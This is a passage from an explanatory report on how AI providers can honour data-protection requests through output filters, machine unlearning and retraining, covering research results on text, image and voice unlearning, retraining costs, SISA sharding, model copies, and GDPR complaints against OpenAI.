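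On RWKU, the method beat the next best by 34% on forgetting and stayed competitive on other knowledge. For Hanna, this would be better than a filter in one respect, because the refusal is in the weights, so a deployer who downloads the model gets it too. But the training rewards the model for withholding the town, which may still be in the weights. A model retrained without her data would guess or answer that it doesn't know her, rather than refuse. Like a block list, a refusal that appears only for Hanna can reveal that she complained.

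### Which facts should the model forget?

A provider has to decide what goes into the forget set before it can use most of these methods. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) distinguishes forgetting listed items from forgetting everything about a person. It cites earlier work which found that many methods achieve only the first, and that results depend heavily on the quality of the forget set. If the provider enters one sentence about Hanna's home town, the model may stop completing that sentence but still name the town when asked a differently worded question. To do better, the provider would have to collect or generate many statements about her, even though she had asked it to hold less data.

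None of the benchmarks tests this on a person like Hanna. TOFU uses fictional authors, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the people in RWKU as celebrities. Private people appear in far fewer documents, which could make them easier to remove, but could also make it harder to avoid affecting people with similar names and jobs.

Models that process images as well as text have more ways to identify someone. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) created 60 synthetic people, each with 24 images and a set of personal records, and trained six models on them. They tried to remove five people and asked questions that hadn't been part of the training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The MMUN-Lang method changes only the weights most relevant to language, and R2MU targets the model's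 internal representations of its reasoning.

| | Facts about the forgotten people | Their names, from a record or image | Relationships, from combined clues | Facts about the other 55 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the profiles | 10.5 | 20.9 | 24.4 | 9.5 |
| After training, before unlearning | 98.6 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 100 |
| NPO | 97.1 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 100 |
| MMUN-Lang | 44.8 | 49.1 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
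| R2MU | 12.4 | 20.9 | 24.4 | 9.1 |

With MMUN-Lang, the model lost more than half of its ability to state facts about the five people, but it could still work out their relationships from clues. R2MU appeared to remove the five people completely, but the last column shows that the model had forgotten everyone else too. A provider that asked the model only about the claimant would miss this. On the larger 8B model, MMUN-Lang reduced the score on facts about the forgotten people to 14.3%, but the score on facts about the others also fell, to 64%.

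Sun and colleagues also warn that reducing one risk can increase another. After MMUN-Lang was applied, the smallest model recognised that two pictures or records belonged to the same forgotten person 92.5% of the time, up from 42.5%. This result is weak evidence because every pair in that test did belong to one person, so a model that answered "yes" more often would score higher, and the rate for the other people also rose steeply.

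### Erasing a face from an image generator

A diffusion image generator starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. To make a picture of a named actor, the model predicts the noise to remove both with the name in the prompt and without any prompt. The difference between the two predictions points towards the actor's face.

Gandikota and colleagues used this difference to erase concepts in 2023, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train the new one to make this prediction whenever it sees the name:

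new(name) = old(no prompt) − η × [old(name) − old(no prompt)]

When a prompt includes the name, the new model steers the image away from the face, and η sets how far. Other methods edit the layers that pass words to the image part of the model, so that the actor's name has the same effect as a neutral phrase such as "a man".

These methods work fairly well on celebrities' names. The main difficulty is that faces have much in common, so erasing one can distort others. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) presents CARE, a method meant to separate one person's distinctive features from the structure faces share. When CARE erased Bruce Lee, the score for how well the pictures still matched his name fell to 18.4, compared with 20.7 for an earlier method. The damage score for pictures of Tom Cruise fell from 13.1 to 5.9.

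Removing one person is harder when a picture includes several people. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested prompts that named two celebrities, one to erase and one to keep. Most existing methods either changed the whole picture or failed to remove the celebrity meant to be erased. The paper's own method did better on both counts overall. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) erased ten celebrities at once and tested the result on 2,000 images. Training on the names in many different prompts, rather than on the names alone, improved both the erasure and the preservation of other content.

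In video, the removal has to hold in every frame, because a face that shows in only a few is enough to identify someone. In *EraseSAE* (2026), two simpler methods left recognisable features in several frames. The paper's method assigns separate internal features to each of five celebrities, so that switching off one person's features should leave the other four unaffected.

All of this concerns people a model can draw by name. If training has not linked Hanna's name to her face, there is nothing to erase, and someone who uploads her photograph can still get a picture of her. Voice cloning nearly always works from an uploaded recording, so voice researchers have had to pursue a different goal.

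### Making a model refuse to copy a voice

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, show why the usual definition of unlearning fails for voices. They trained VoiceBox, a speech generator that copies a voice from a three-second sample, on about 50,000 hours of speech from some 7,000 people. Then they retrained it from scratch without the data from ten of those people. The retrained model could still copy the ten speakers almost as well as before. The average similarity between their samples and the model's imitations fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. For comparison, two real recordings of the same person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of different people scored 0.09.

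The researchers therefore set a different goal. Given a sample of a forgotten speaker, the model should read the text correctly in some other voice, and not always the same one, because a fixed disguise might be reversible. Their method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), works as follows:

1. The original model reads a text without any voice sample, which produces a random voice.
2. The new model receives the same text together with a sample of the forgotten speaker, and training moves its output towards the random voice.
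3. For all other speakers, the new model continues its ordinary training, so that it still copies them.

After this, similarity to the ten forgotten speakers was 0.169, about the same as between two strangers, while similarity for other speakers fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Gradient ascent did much worse, with 0.402 for the forgotten speakers and 0.437 for the others. In a listening test, 25 people rated the imitations' similarity to the forgotten speakers from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.44 to 1.28.

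The method also worked on a person who wasn't in the training data, for whom similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) states that TGU cannot handle such people, but this experiment contradicts that, though with only one speaker. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) found that voices from outside the training data were easier to suppress. So Hanna could ask for this protection whether or not the provider had trained on her broadcasts, but she would have to supply recordings. The ten speakers had about 20 minutes of recordings each, and 15 of those minutes were used for the unlearning.

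This may not count as forgetting. To avoid copying Hanna's voice, the model has to recognise it, so it must learn something about her voice that it may not have contained before. The result is closer to a block list inside the weights. The block seems precise, because after TGU the model still copied permitted speakers who sounded like a forgotten speaker, with hardly any loss of similarity. That protects other people's access to the product, but it also means that unlearning Hanna's voice probably wouldn't change a stock narrator made from an actress who sounds like her.

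TGU's results depend on the speech generator. When Lee and colleagues applied TGU to a different generator, F5-TTS, similarity to the forgotten speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, after 430 hours of training on two graphics processors. Their own method, TruS, needs no training. It compares the model's internal activity for the protected speaker with the average for 30 other people and, as the model generates speech, subtracts what is distinctive to that speaker. With TruS, similarity fell to 0.477 for speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for others. The method works immediately and takes little computation, but the voices remain quite similar, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the subtraction.

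### Voices for a hundred people

Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted TGU to a third generator, StyleTTS2, and developed a variant. They tried to suppress 1, 15 and 100 speakers and measured the AUC, which here is the probability that a random imitation of a permitted speaker is closer to that speaker's sample than a random imitation of a forgotten speaker is to theirs. A value of 0.5 means that the model imitates both groups equally closely.

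| | 1 speaker | 15 speakers | 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best change to the weights | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Filter with speaker recognition software | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Filter that always recognises the speaker | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The realistic filter failed because its software mistook strangers for people on the list and replaced the strangers' voices too. The perfect filter is hypothetical, but it shows that recognition errors are the main limit on filtering. Changing the weights worked best for one person, but it raised the share of words that came out wrong for the forgotten speaker from 2.7% to 7.9%. With 100 speakers, most of the separation disappeared.

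The researchers also report, as an unsolved problem, that when the model avoided one forgotten speaker's voice, the replacement often sounded very similar to another forgotten speaker. They treat this as leakage, but the perfect filter, which used random permitted voices, scored nearly the same. With 100 forgotten speakers, almost any voice will resemble one of them by this measure.

### What happens when requests arrive one after another?

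Kim, Kim and colleagues removed up to ten speakers in a single run, but real claimants file on different days. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, tested what happens to the first person removed when the provider handles the next request. The table shows similarity scores for VoiceBox. The researchers count a score above 0.32 for a forgotten speaker, or below 0.46 for a permitted speaker, as a failure. SGU is a simpler relative of TGU, and CORTIS is the researchers' new method.

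| Method | First speaker after request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 | Permitted speakers after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.649 |
| TGU | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| SGU | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.315 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.557 |

With TGU, the second removal request almost completely restored the model's ability to copy the first person's voice. The term that preserves its ability to copy other speakers trains it to copy voices in general, so once the first person's recordings are no longer part of the training, nothing stops the model from copying that person again. If Hanna were the first claimant, she would lose her protection without being told when the next person filed a claim.

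The provider could repeat the unlearning for everyone with each new request, but then it would have to keep recordings of all the people who had asked it to delete their data. Repeating it would also take longer with every request, reaching 87.5 hours on two A100 graphics processors by the third, compared with 29 hours for a single TGU run.

CORTIS avoids this in two ways. It changes only the 30% of weights that matter most for the new speaker and least for other voices and earlier requests. It then removes from each update the part that could undo earlier work:

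δ_new = δ − *UU*ᵀδ

Here δ is the planned change to the weights, and the columns of *U* are the main directions in which earlier requests moved them. Without the second step, the first two speakers' scores rose to 0.334 and 0.397 by the third request. With it, all forgotten speakers' scores stayed below 0.2 through five requests, and each request took 3.5 hours. The provider can delete the claimants' recordings but has to keep measurements computed from them. The model also copies permitted users' voices less accurately than before.

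A similar projection helps with text. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) removed 20 celebrities from a small Llama model in five requests of four people each. The projection kept the model's performance on other knowledge stable, where it otherwise fluctuated or declined. Adding the projection to NPO made the model forget considerably more while remaining equally useful. *ROVER* addresses the same conflict between successive removals in generative models, along with attempts to restore the removed identities. These methods are promising, but five requests is a small test when a provider may receive thousands.

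### Can the forgotten material come back?

An update unrelated to a claimant may undo the unlearning. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment, training on general facts led the model to output more of the Enron addresses. Nobody had tried to unlearn those addresses, but unlearned data that remain in a model's weights might reappear in its output in the same way.

Researchers also test whether an attacker can recover the removed facts. In *RepSelect* (2026), the developer uses 801 passages to make a model unlearn ten famous people, and an attacker then trains the model on a random 400 of those passages. The model is tested with fill-in-the-blank questions about the same people. If it can again recall facts that are missing from the attacker's passages, those facts were still in the weights. This would be a good test for Hanna's case too. The provider could train a copy of the model on her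 profession and clinic and see whether it starts to name her town.

Kim, Kim and colleagues tried to recover their ten forgotten voices. With 15 minutes of speech per person, similarity rose to 0.735, higher than before the unlearning, but the model lost much of its ability to copy anyone else. With one minute per person, the attempt failed. The researchers argue that an attacker with 15 minutes per person has built a new model for those ten voices rather than recovered the old one, and could do the same with other speech software. That is fair, since no change to one provider's model can stop someone who has enough recordings and another program. Voice unlearning therefore protects Hanna mainly from casual users with a short clip.

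Compressing a model after unlearning can restore knowledge that seemed to have been removed. To run a model on cheaper hardware, developers often round its weights to a small number of possible values. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, to protect other knowledge, so rounding can give many of them the same values they would have had without unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that when unlearning methods protected other knowledge in this way, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. The paper proposes making larger changes to the few weights that matter most for the data to be forgotten. Even with this change, a provider should test the compressed version if that is the one its customers use.

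### Comparing the model before and after

Unlearning can expose the person it is supposed to protect. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that someone who can query a model both before and after unlearning learns more than from either version alone. In earlier studies, such comparisons made it easier to tell whether a person's data had been in the training set, and in some cases attackers reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence. Both exact and approximate unlearning methods have this problem.

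Suppose Hanna's former partner has saved the old version of a downloadable model. He asks both it and the new version where she lives. If the old one often names a particular town and the new one never does, he learns that the town was probably correct and that she cared enough to have it removed. A stranger could run the same comparison over a long list of names to find out who had complained.

A provider can make this harder by processing many requests together and releasing the result only as part of a larger update that also changes thousands of other answers. It can also withdraw the old version from its own service. But it can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so an open model's old weights remain a risk however good the unlearning is.

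### How could a provider show that it worked?

With TOFU, researchers can compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the data. A commercial provider doesn't have that second model, and Grasshoff and colleagues note that there is no standard way to verify approximate unlearning. The provider can use the invented names from its earlier investigation as a partial substitute. If the model names Hanna's town no more often when asked about her than when asked about invented physiotherapists with her surname, it is behaving roughly as a retrained model would. The provider should repeat the comparison with other wordings, and again after the model is compressed or updated. It should also test the model's answers about her colleagues and namesakes.

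Even good results would leave some doubt about whether the methods work on larger models. Pang and colleagues, for example, worked with language models of 7 and 8 billion weights, and the largest commercial models are far bigger. A provider also cannot estimate its costs from the hours the voice experiments took.

### Do providers use unlearning for individual requests?

The commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make to claimants concern a model's outputs. A company could fulfil them with a filter, unlearning or both, so they don't show whether it changes the model's weights for individual claimants.

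If the provider tells Hanna that it has "removed" her home town, she would have to ask whether it changed the weights or only blocked the answer, and which versions of the model the change covers. If it used unlearning, she should also ask whether it will test her case again after processing other people's requests.

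## What does retraining achieve, and how do the three remedies compare?

After unlearning, Hanna's home town may still be in the model's weights. Retraining removes that doubt, because a model trained from scratch without her staff page can't have memorised it. CNIL considers retraining the most effective technique available. For a large chatbot it is also by far the most expensive, and it helps only with statements that came from the training data.

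### What the provider needs

The provider needs its old training data to retrain the model, but CNIL accepts that it may have had no duty to keep that data. A provider that has deleted the data could collect the same websites again, but many pages will have changed, and the new model would differ from the old one in ways unrelated to Hanna.

The provider then has to find every document that gives her home town. It can find the staff page through an index of web addresses, but not a directory that copied the page or a newspaper article that paraphrases it. If it misses one, removing the others still helps, because models memorise a fact less well when it appears less often. But the provider can't promise that the new model wasn't trained on the fact.

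The provider also risks deleting too much. If it removes every page that contains Hanna's name, it loses pages about other people with the same name. It would do better to cut the sentences about her or replace her name in them.

Hanna's town could return after retraining if the old model mentioned it in text that the provider uses to train the new one. This is unlikely for a little-known physiotherapist, but a search that covers only web pages would miss it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) mentions that AI companies spend part of their research budgets on generating synthetic data. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training.

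After retraining, the provider has to test the model again. Testing can delay a release, as when OpenAI held back Astra for extra safety tests because of the model's hacking abilities. A retrained copy of an existing model would probably raise fewer new questions than a new generation, but the provider can't simply reuse the old results, because the new weights may behave differently.

### How would anyone know that the data are gone?

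Nobody can verify that a retrained model left out the claimant's data by comparing its weights with the old ones. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that training draws its data in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights, and two runs on different data could even end with the same weights. The researchers therefore count unlearning as successful if, over many runs, it produces the same distribution of models as training without the claimant's data.

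The evidence is then a record of what the provider did, such as the list of files in the training run and the code that read them. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that a provider could publish its code or let a data protection authority audit it. Their guarantee assumes an honest provider, because an auditor who reads the code must still trust that the provider ran it on the listed files. Hanna is in a weaker position than an auditor. She can ask the provider to name the first model version whose training data excluded her page, then ask that version where she comes from.

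### What retraining cannot fix

A correct answer to that question wouldn't prove that the provider had failed, because the new model may still guess the town from her surname.

No document supports the fraud conviction, so the effect of retraining on that claim is largely unpredictable. Because training is partly random, the new model might generate the claim less often, generate it more often, or generate a different accusation against her. But if the model learned an error from a document, such as a page that confuses Hanna with a namesake, the provider can correct the page and retrain.

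Retraining also leaves the search company's mismatch unchanged, and it doesn't stop a user from uploading one of Hanna's old broadcasts or an actress from sounding like her.

### How much does it cost to train a frontier model again?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It also estimates that the training took 246 million hours of computing on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips, running continuously, would take a little over 100 days. That is longer than the three months the GDPR allows for even a complex request, and testing would add more time.

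Outside estimates of a model's emissions can differ widely. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's at about 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tonnes. A provider that cites the environmental impact of retraining as a reason to refuse a request should therefore supply its own measurements.

Training costs have probably risen since Grok 4. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for this year's frontier models and projections of one to three billion for late 2027. These figures rest partly on a consultancy's work, but they fit the longer trend in Epoch AI's data on 45 frontier models, where the cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for Astra, its largest training run so far.

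Retraining a model costs much less than developing it did. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research that a provider wouldn't have to repeat to train the same design again.

A large company could afford to retrain once. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $500 million run would cost about 5% of that. But retraining separately for 100 claimants would cost $50 billion, more than the company would spend on computing and infrastructure in a year at that rate.

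### Smaller voice, image and video models

The cost argument is much weaker for smaller models. The table gives rough estimates of the computing cost of one training run, excluding staff and failed experiments.

| Model | Output | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | Speech | $2,000 to $4,000 |
| PixArt-α | Images | $26,000 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Images | $320,000 |
| Hailuo 02 | Video | $18 million |
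| Grok 4 | Text | $490 million |

The developers of F5-TTS trained it for just over a week on eight A100 processors, or about 1,350 processor-hours. The estimate in the table prices these at $1.50 to $3 an hour, which Denain and Wu assume for a newer chip. Both image estimates come from PixArt-α's developers, who published them in 2023 to show how cheap their model was. For Hailuo 02, made by the Chinese company MiniMax, the table gives the middle of Denain and Wu's range. They think the true cost is probably between $5 million and $51 million.

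For a speech generator, retraining may not take much more computing time than unlearning. Lee and colleagues' run of Teacher-Guided Unlearning on F5-TTS took 860 processor-hours. Training the whole model from scratch took about 60% more, although the processors may have differed.

Retraining a speech generator is most useful for a stock voice. Suppose the audio app's maker adapted a general speech model with recordings of several newsreaders, including Hanna. The maker could repeat only the adaptation, starting from the general model and leaving out her recordings. That would take far less computing than the original training, and the narrator's voice would change to the extent that it came from her.

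Repeating only the last step of training also works for text. If Hanna's former employer trained a provider's model further on its old staff directory, the employer can return to the provider's version and repeat its own training without her entry. It could not credibly claim that this retraining would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Image generators are in between. If a model produces a near-identical copy of someone's portrait, its maker could retrain it without the portrait for perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. A small company might find that hard to afford for a single claim, but not for a yearly update covering all the claims it has received.

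### Splitting the training data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues looked for a way to retrain only part of a model. In their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the provider prepares for deletion requests before it trains anything:

1. It divides the training data at random into separate parts, called shards.
2. It trains one model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
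3. It feeds each shard to its model in slices, and saves the weights before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a question, it combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.

If a claimant's document is in shard 7, the provider deletes the document and retrains only that shard's model, starting from the weights it saved just before training on the slice that contained the document. The other models were not trained on the document, so SISA is an exact method.

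With 20 shards, handling one request takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. Slices reduce this a little further. If the document is equally likely to be in any slice, the provider has to repeat about two thirds of the shard's training on average, however many slices it uses.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Suppose *K* requests arrive, and each affects one random shard out of *S*. A particular shard escapes one request with probability 1 − 1/*S*, and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ. The average number of shards that the provider has to retrain is therefore

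*S* × [1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ]

With 20 shards and no slices, this gives the following costs as shares of one full retraining:

| Requests | Shards affected, on average | Cost if handled together | Cost if handled one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% | 25% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% | 300% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% | 500% |

Twenty requests affect about 13 shards, and 100 affect nearly all of them. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit ends when there are about three times as many requests as shards, which is the 60-request row. A provider that handles requests one at a time does even worse, because it retrains the same shards repeatedly. *IDSISA* (2026) measured this on a small image classifier and found that SISA's total retraining time rose from 147 to 927 minutes as single requests accumulated.

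### What SISA costs in accuracy

Each model sees only a fraction of the data, so it learns less. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each on three sorting tasks:

| Task | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records, 2 categories | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Photos of house numbers, 10 categories | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
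| ImageNet photos, 1,000 categories | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

For ImageNet, the last column shows how much less often the right category was among the model's top five guesses. The tasks differ in speed mostly because they involve different numbers of requests. Accuracy differs because ImageNet is a harder task, with 1,000 categories that leave few examples of each in any one shard.

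Models for simple tasks lose little accuracy when their training data is split into many more shards. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), a small model classified sentences as positive or negative with 80.7% accuracy using 5 shards and 78.6% using 200. Retraining one shard became more than 50 times faster. Writing good answers to any question is much harder, so these results are weak evidence about chatbots.

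A chatbot built this way would also be expensive to run, because 20 models would have to combine their predictions for every token of an answer. If each were as large as an ordinary chatbot's model, every answer would need 20 times the computing. Smaller models would give worse answers. *SoK* (2026) concludes that later improvements haven't removed this conflict between the computing needed for deletion and the computing needed for scale.

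Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss by starting from a model already trained on public data and using SISA only for further training. With ten shards, the loss on a task with 100 categories fell to about 4 percentage points. But the guarantee then covers only the later data. If Hanna's staff page was in the public data, no shard contains it, and the provider would have to retrain the original model to remove it.

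*IDSISA* tries to recover some accuracy by letting the shards' models learn from each other. But what one model learned from a claimant's document can then spread to the others. To keep the guarantee, the provider has to trace which models learned from the affected one and retrain those too.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes recording the training of a single language model in enough detail to replay it, including the order of the data and the random choices. The provider can then repeat the run without the claimant's documents. If it has also saved the weights at intervals, it can start from the last version saved before any of those documents were used. This works well when the documents entered late in training, but if one entered in the first week, the provider has to repeat almost everything.

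### When one person is in many shards

The arithmetic assumes that each claimant's data are in one shard. The assumption fits CNIL's example of the insurance model, where each person has one case file that the developer can keep in one shard. But if 20 web pages mention Hanna's home town and are spread at random over 20 shards, they would affect about 13 shards, so her request alone would require as much retraining as 20 single-page requests. Ten claimants with ten pages each would affect nearly all the shards.

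Models are more likely to memorise data that is repeated, so people whose data has been memorised are likely to have it in many shards. SISA has to retrain every affected shard, so it saves the least retraining on the claims with the strongest evidence.

A provider could group documents by how likely they are to attract deletion requests, for example by putting local news archives and staff directories together. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this approach for a company with users in three countries, one of which produced requests at several times the rate of the others. Putting the riskier data into fewer, smaller shards reduced retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. The researchers warn that such grouping could make a model less fair if people from one group ask for deletion more often, because the data about that group would all be in a few small shards.

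They also argue that requests are rare enough for SISA to work, citing Google research that puts the rate at around one per million items of data. But the saving depends on the number of requests per shard. At that rate, five billion web pages would bring 5,000 requests, far more than the 60 at which 20 shards stop helping. The provider could create more shards, but would then have more models to train and run.

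### Waiting for the next training run

CNIL's suggestion of periodic retraining, with filters in the meantime, is more practical for a chatbot. Retraining a $490 million model only to comply with 10,000 requests would cost $49,000 per request. If the provider was going to train a new model anyway, each request would add only the cost of finding and removing the documents.

The drawback for Hanna is the wait. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes frontier training as a run of weeks or months that happens once per model generation. If she files in March and the provider fixed its training set in February, she has to wait for the next run, and the filter might have to protect her for more than a year. The wait may also grow, since frontier training runs have been getting about 40% longer each year, according to Epoch AI. It expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months,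 probably in about 2027, because longer runs make little economic sense while chips and methods are improving.

A new version number doesn't mean the wait is over, because companies often build several products on the same base model, each with some additional training. If the provider releases version 5.1 in June and version 5.2 in September, both may use a base model that learned her home town two years ago. She should ask when the provider last trained the base model from scratch.

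The provider also has to keep its software from collecting the page again. This requires a list of what to exclude, which means keeping some data about people who asked it to delete their data. CNIL encourages this kind of "rejection list", which would let a company respect an objection before it collects anything. A list of web addresses reveals relatively little, but it misses copies at other addresses. To catch those, the provider would have to store Hanna's name and the name of her town, and search new text for the two near each other.

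If a model reveals someone's home town and this does no harm, it is probably fair for the provider to filter the output and remove the information from the data for the next training run. That is not enough for someone in hiding, who may need the provider to try unlearning in the meantime. Even if retraining succeeds, the old model may still be in use elsewhere.

### Following the remedy to copies

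The provider's duties depend on how it distributes the model. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three situations:

| How others use the model | What the provider has to do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the provider's own service | Replace the model on its own computers | Old versions that the provider keeps available |
| As a copy given to selected companies | Tell each recipient about the erasure or correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19) | Recipients that don't update |
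| As a public download | Take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the erasure request, given the technology and cost (Article 17(2)) | Copies whose holders nobody can trace |

When a deployer's chatbot sends each question to the provider's computers, the provider can change the model for all its customers at once. Some deployers stay on an older version because they have tested their product with it, so the provider must also set a date to withdraw that version.

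If the provider has given copies of the model to other companies, CNIL expects it to supply them with an updated one and, if necessary, to require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. Under Article 19, Hanna can ask the provider who the recipients are. The article also covers training data, so a provider that shared its data set with another developer has to tell that developer about the deletion. CNIL recommends that providers log downloads and use licences that oblige recipients to carry out later deletions.

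Downloaded copies of public models are the hardest to reach. Grasshoff and colleagues note that users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. Many of those downloads are repeats by the same users, but Meta still couldn't write to everyone who has a copy. Article 17(2) covers only erasure, and Grasshoff and colleagues point out that no equivalent duty exists for corrections to public models. Someone who runs a copy for purely personal purposes is outside the GDPR, so Hanna's former partner would have no duty to update his copy.

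A notice can also do harm. Telling every downloader that Hanna had asked the provider to remove her home town would publicise her name and her request. The provider could instead release a new version with a general note that it reflects data protection requests, and ask people to delete the old one. CNIL recommends publishing such updates and encouraging recipients to replace earlier versions.

Even a recipient that wants to comply may have a lot of work to do. A company that trained the old model further would lose its additions if it installed the new weights over its own, so it has to repeat its training on the new model and test the result. If it has passed its version on, the next company has to do the same. Grasshoff and colleagues call these descendants "models in the dark". Companies typically know only their direct suppliers and customers, so a provider may not know that a clinic's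 booking assistant descends from its model through two other firms.

Some descendants come from more than one model. Developers can merge models, and a product may combine a language model from one company with an image model from another. Developers also train models on another model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If one of those answers had included Hanna's town, the new model could have learned it without anyone copying weights, and the new model's developer would not have received a notice under Article 19.

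Grasshoff and colleagues propose building an update mechanism into published models, like the one that delivers security fixes to phones. They concede that model files are many gigabytes and that nobody can force users to install the updates. Updates would also let an attacker compare the old and new versions, though the attacker would learn less if the model had been fully retrained than if it had unlearned one fact.

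### Comparing the remedies

For most complaints about a chatbot, a filter and exclusion from the next training run work better together than either alone. The filter acts quickly and also covers fabrications, while the new model protects the claimant where the filter doesn't run. Unlearning is most useful when the claimant can't wait for the next model and either the weights are public or the danger is serious. In the table, unlearning means the approximate methods, since SISA works only if the provider chose it before training.

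| | Output filter | Machine unlearning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The system; the weights stay the same | Some or all of the weights | All the weights |
| Origins it can reach | Any origin, if the filter recognises the output | Memorised data; for voices, also uploaded samples of a protected speaker | Memorised data and errors learned from documents |
| Speed | Hours for a name block, longer for a filter that judges context | Hours to weeks in voice experiments | About a week for a small speech generator; months for a frontier model, plus any wait for the next run |
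| Fixed cost | Building the filter and running it on every output | Developing the method and its tests | From a few thousand dollars to hundreds of millions |
| Cost per claim | Writing an entry, correcting mistakes and retesting | Another round of training, plus checks on earlier claimants | Finding and removing the data, if a run is planned anyway |
| Side effects | Blocks accurate answers and people with similar names, faces or voices | Can damage other knowledge or undo earlier removals | Changes unrelated answers, so the whole model needs testing again |
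| Proof of success | Error rates on test prompts | Comparison with invented people; no standard proof | Records of the training data and code |
| Effect on copies | None, unless the deployer installs the filter | Reaches copies whose holders install the new weights | Reaches copies whose holders install the new model; adapted versions need further training |

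## What can a person do when the provider refuses?

If the provider refuses to stop its chatbot from calling Hanna a fraudster, or never replies, she can complain to a data protection authority under the GDPR for free. She can do this in the EU country where she lives or works, or where she thinks the violation took place. The authority can order the provider to grant her request. It can also restrict or ban the use of her data and fine the company. It can't award her compensation, so she would have to sue to get it.

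Hanna can file a complaint with the data protection authority in her own country, but that authority probably won't make the decision. If a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case. For OpenAI, Google, Meta and X, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

### Three complaints against OpenAI

Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy and security researcher, asked ChatGPT for his own biography. It gave a wrong title and date for one of his articles and credited him with others he had not written. His lawyer's *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Gawronski, 2023) describes the correspondence that followed. On 27 March 2023, Olejnik asked OpenAI for the data it held on him and for a correction. OpenAI first replied that it had dealt with the request by blocking ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his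 name. In April, it wrote that it was "unable to change the information in the statement" and offered to stop ChatGPT from generating his name.

Blocking is a poor remedy for a researcher. In *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*, Olejnik calls it "an obvious misunderstanding" of his request. He also says OpenAI never gave him a comprehensible account of the data it held about him, despite an exchange that lasted about three months.

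Olejnik complained to Poland's authority, UODO, in August 2023. He asked it to order OpenAI to give him access, correct the errors, and hand over its data protection impact assessment, a risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. UODO confirmed in *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023) that it was handling the complaint and expected a difficult case. In May 2025, its president said that a decision would come within weeks (Newman, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*, 2025). But Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that by March 2026, no authority except Italy's had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

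The second complaint concerns a public figure's wrong birth date. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed that he was that public figure in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). OpenAI had told him it couldn't filter out only the date. A context classifier would make that excuse weaker today.

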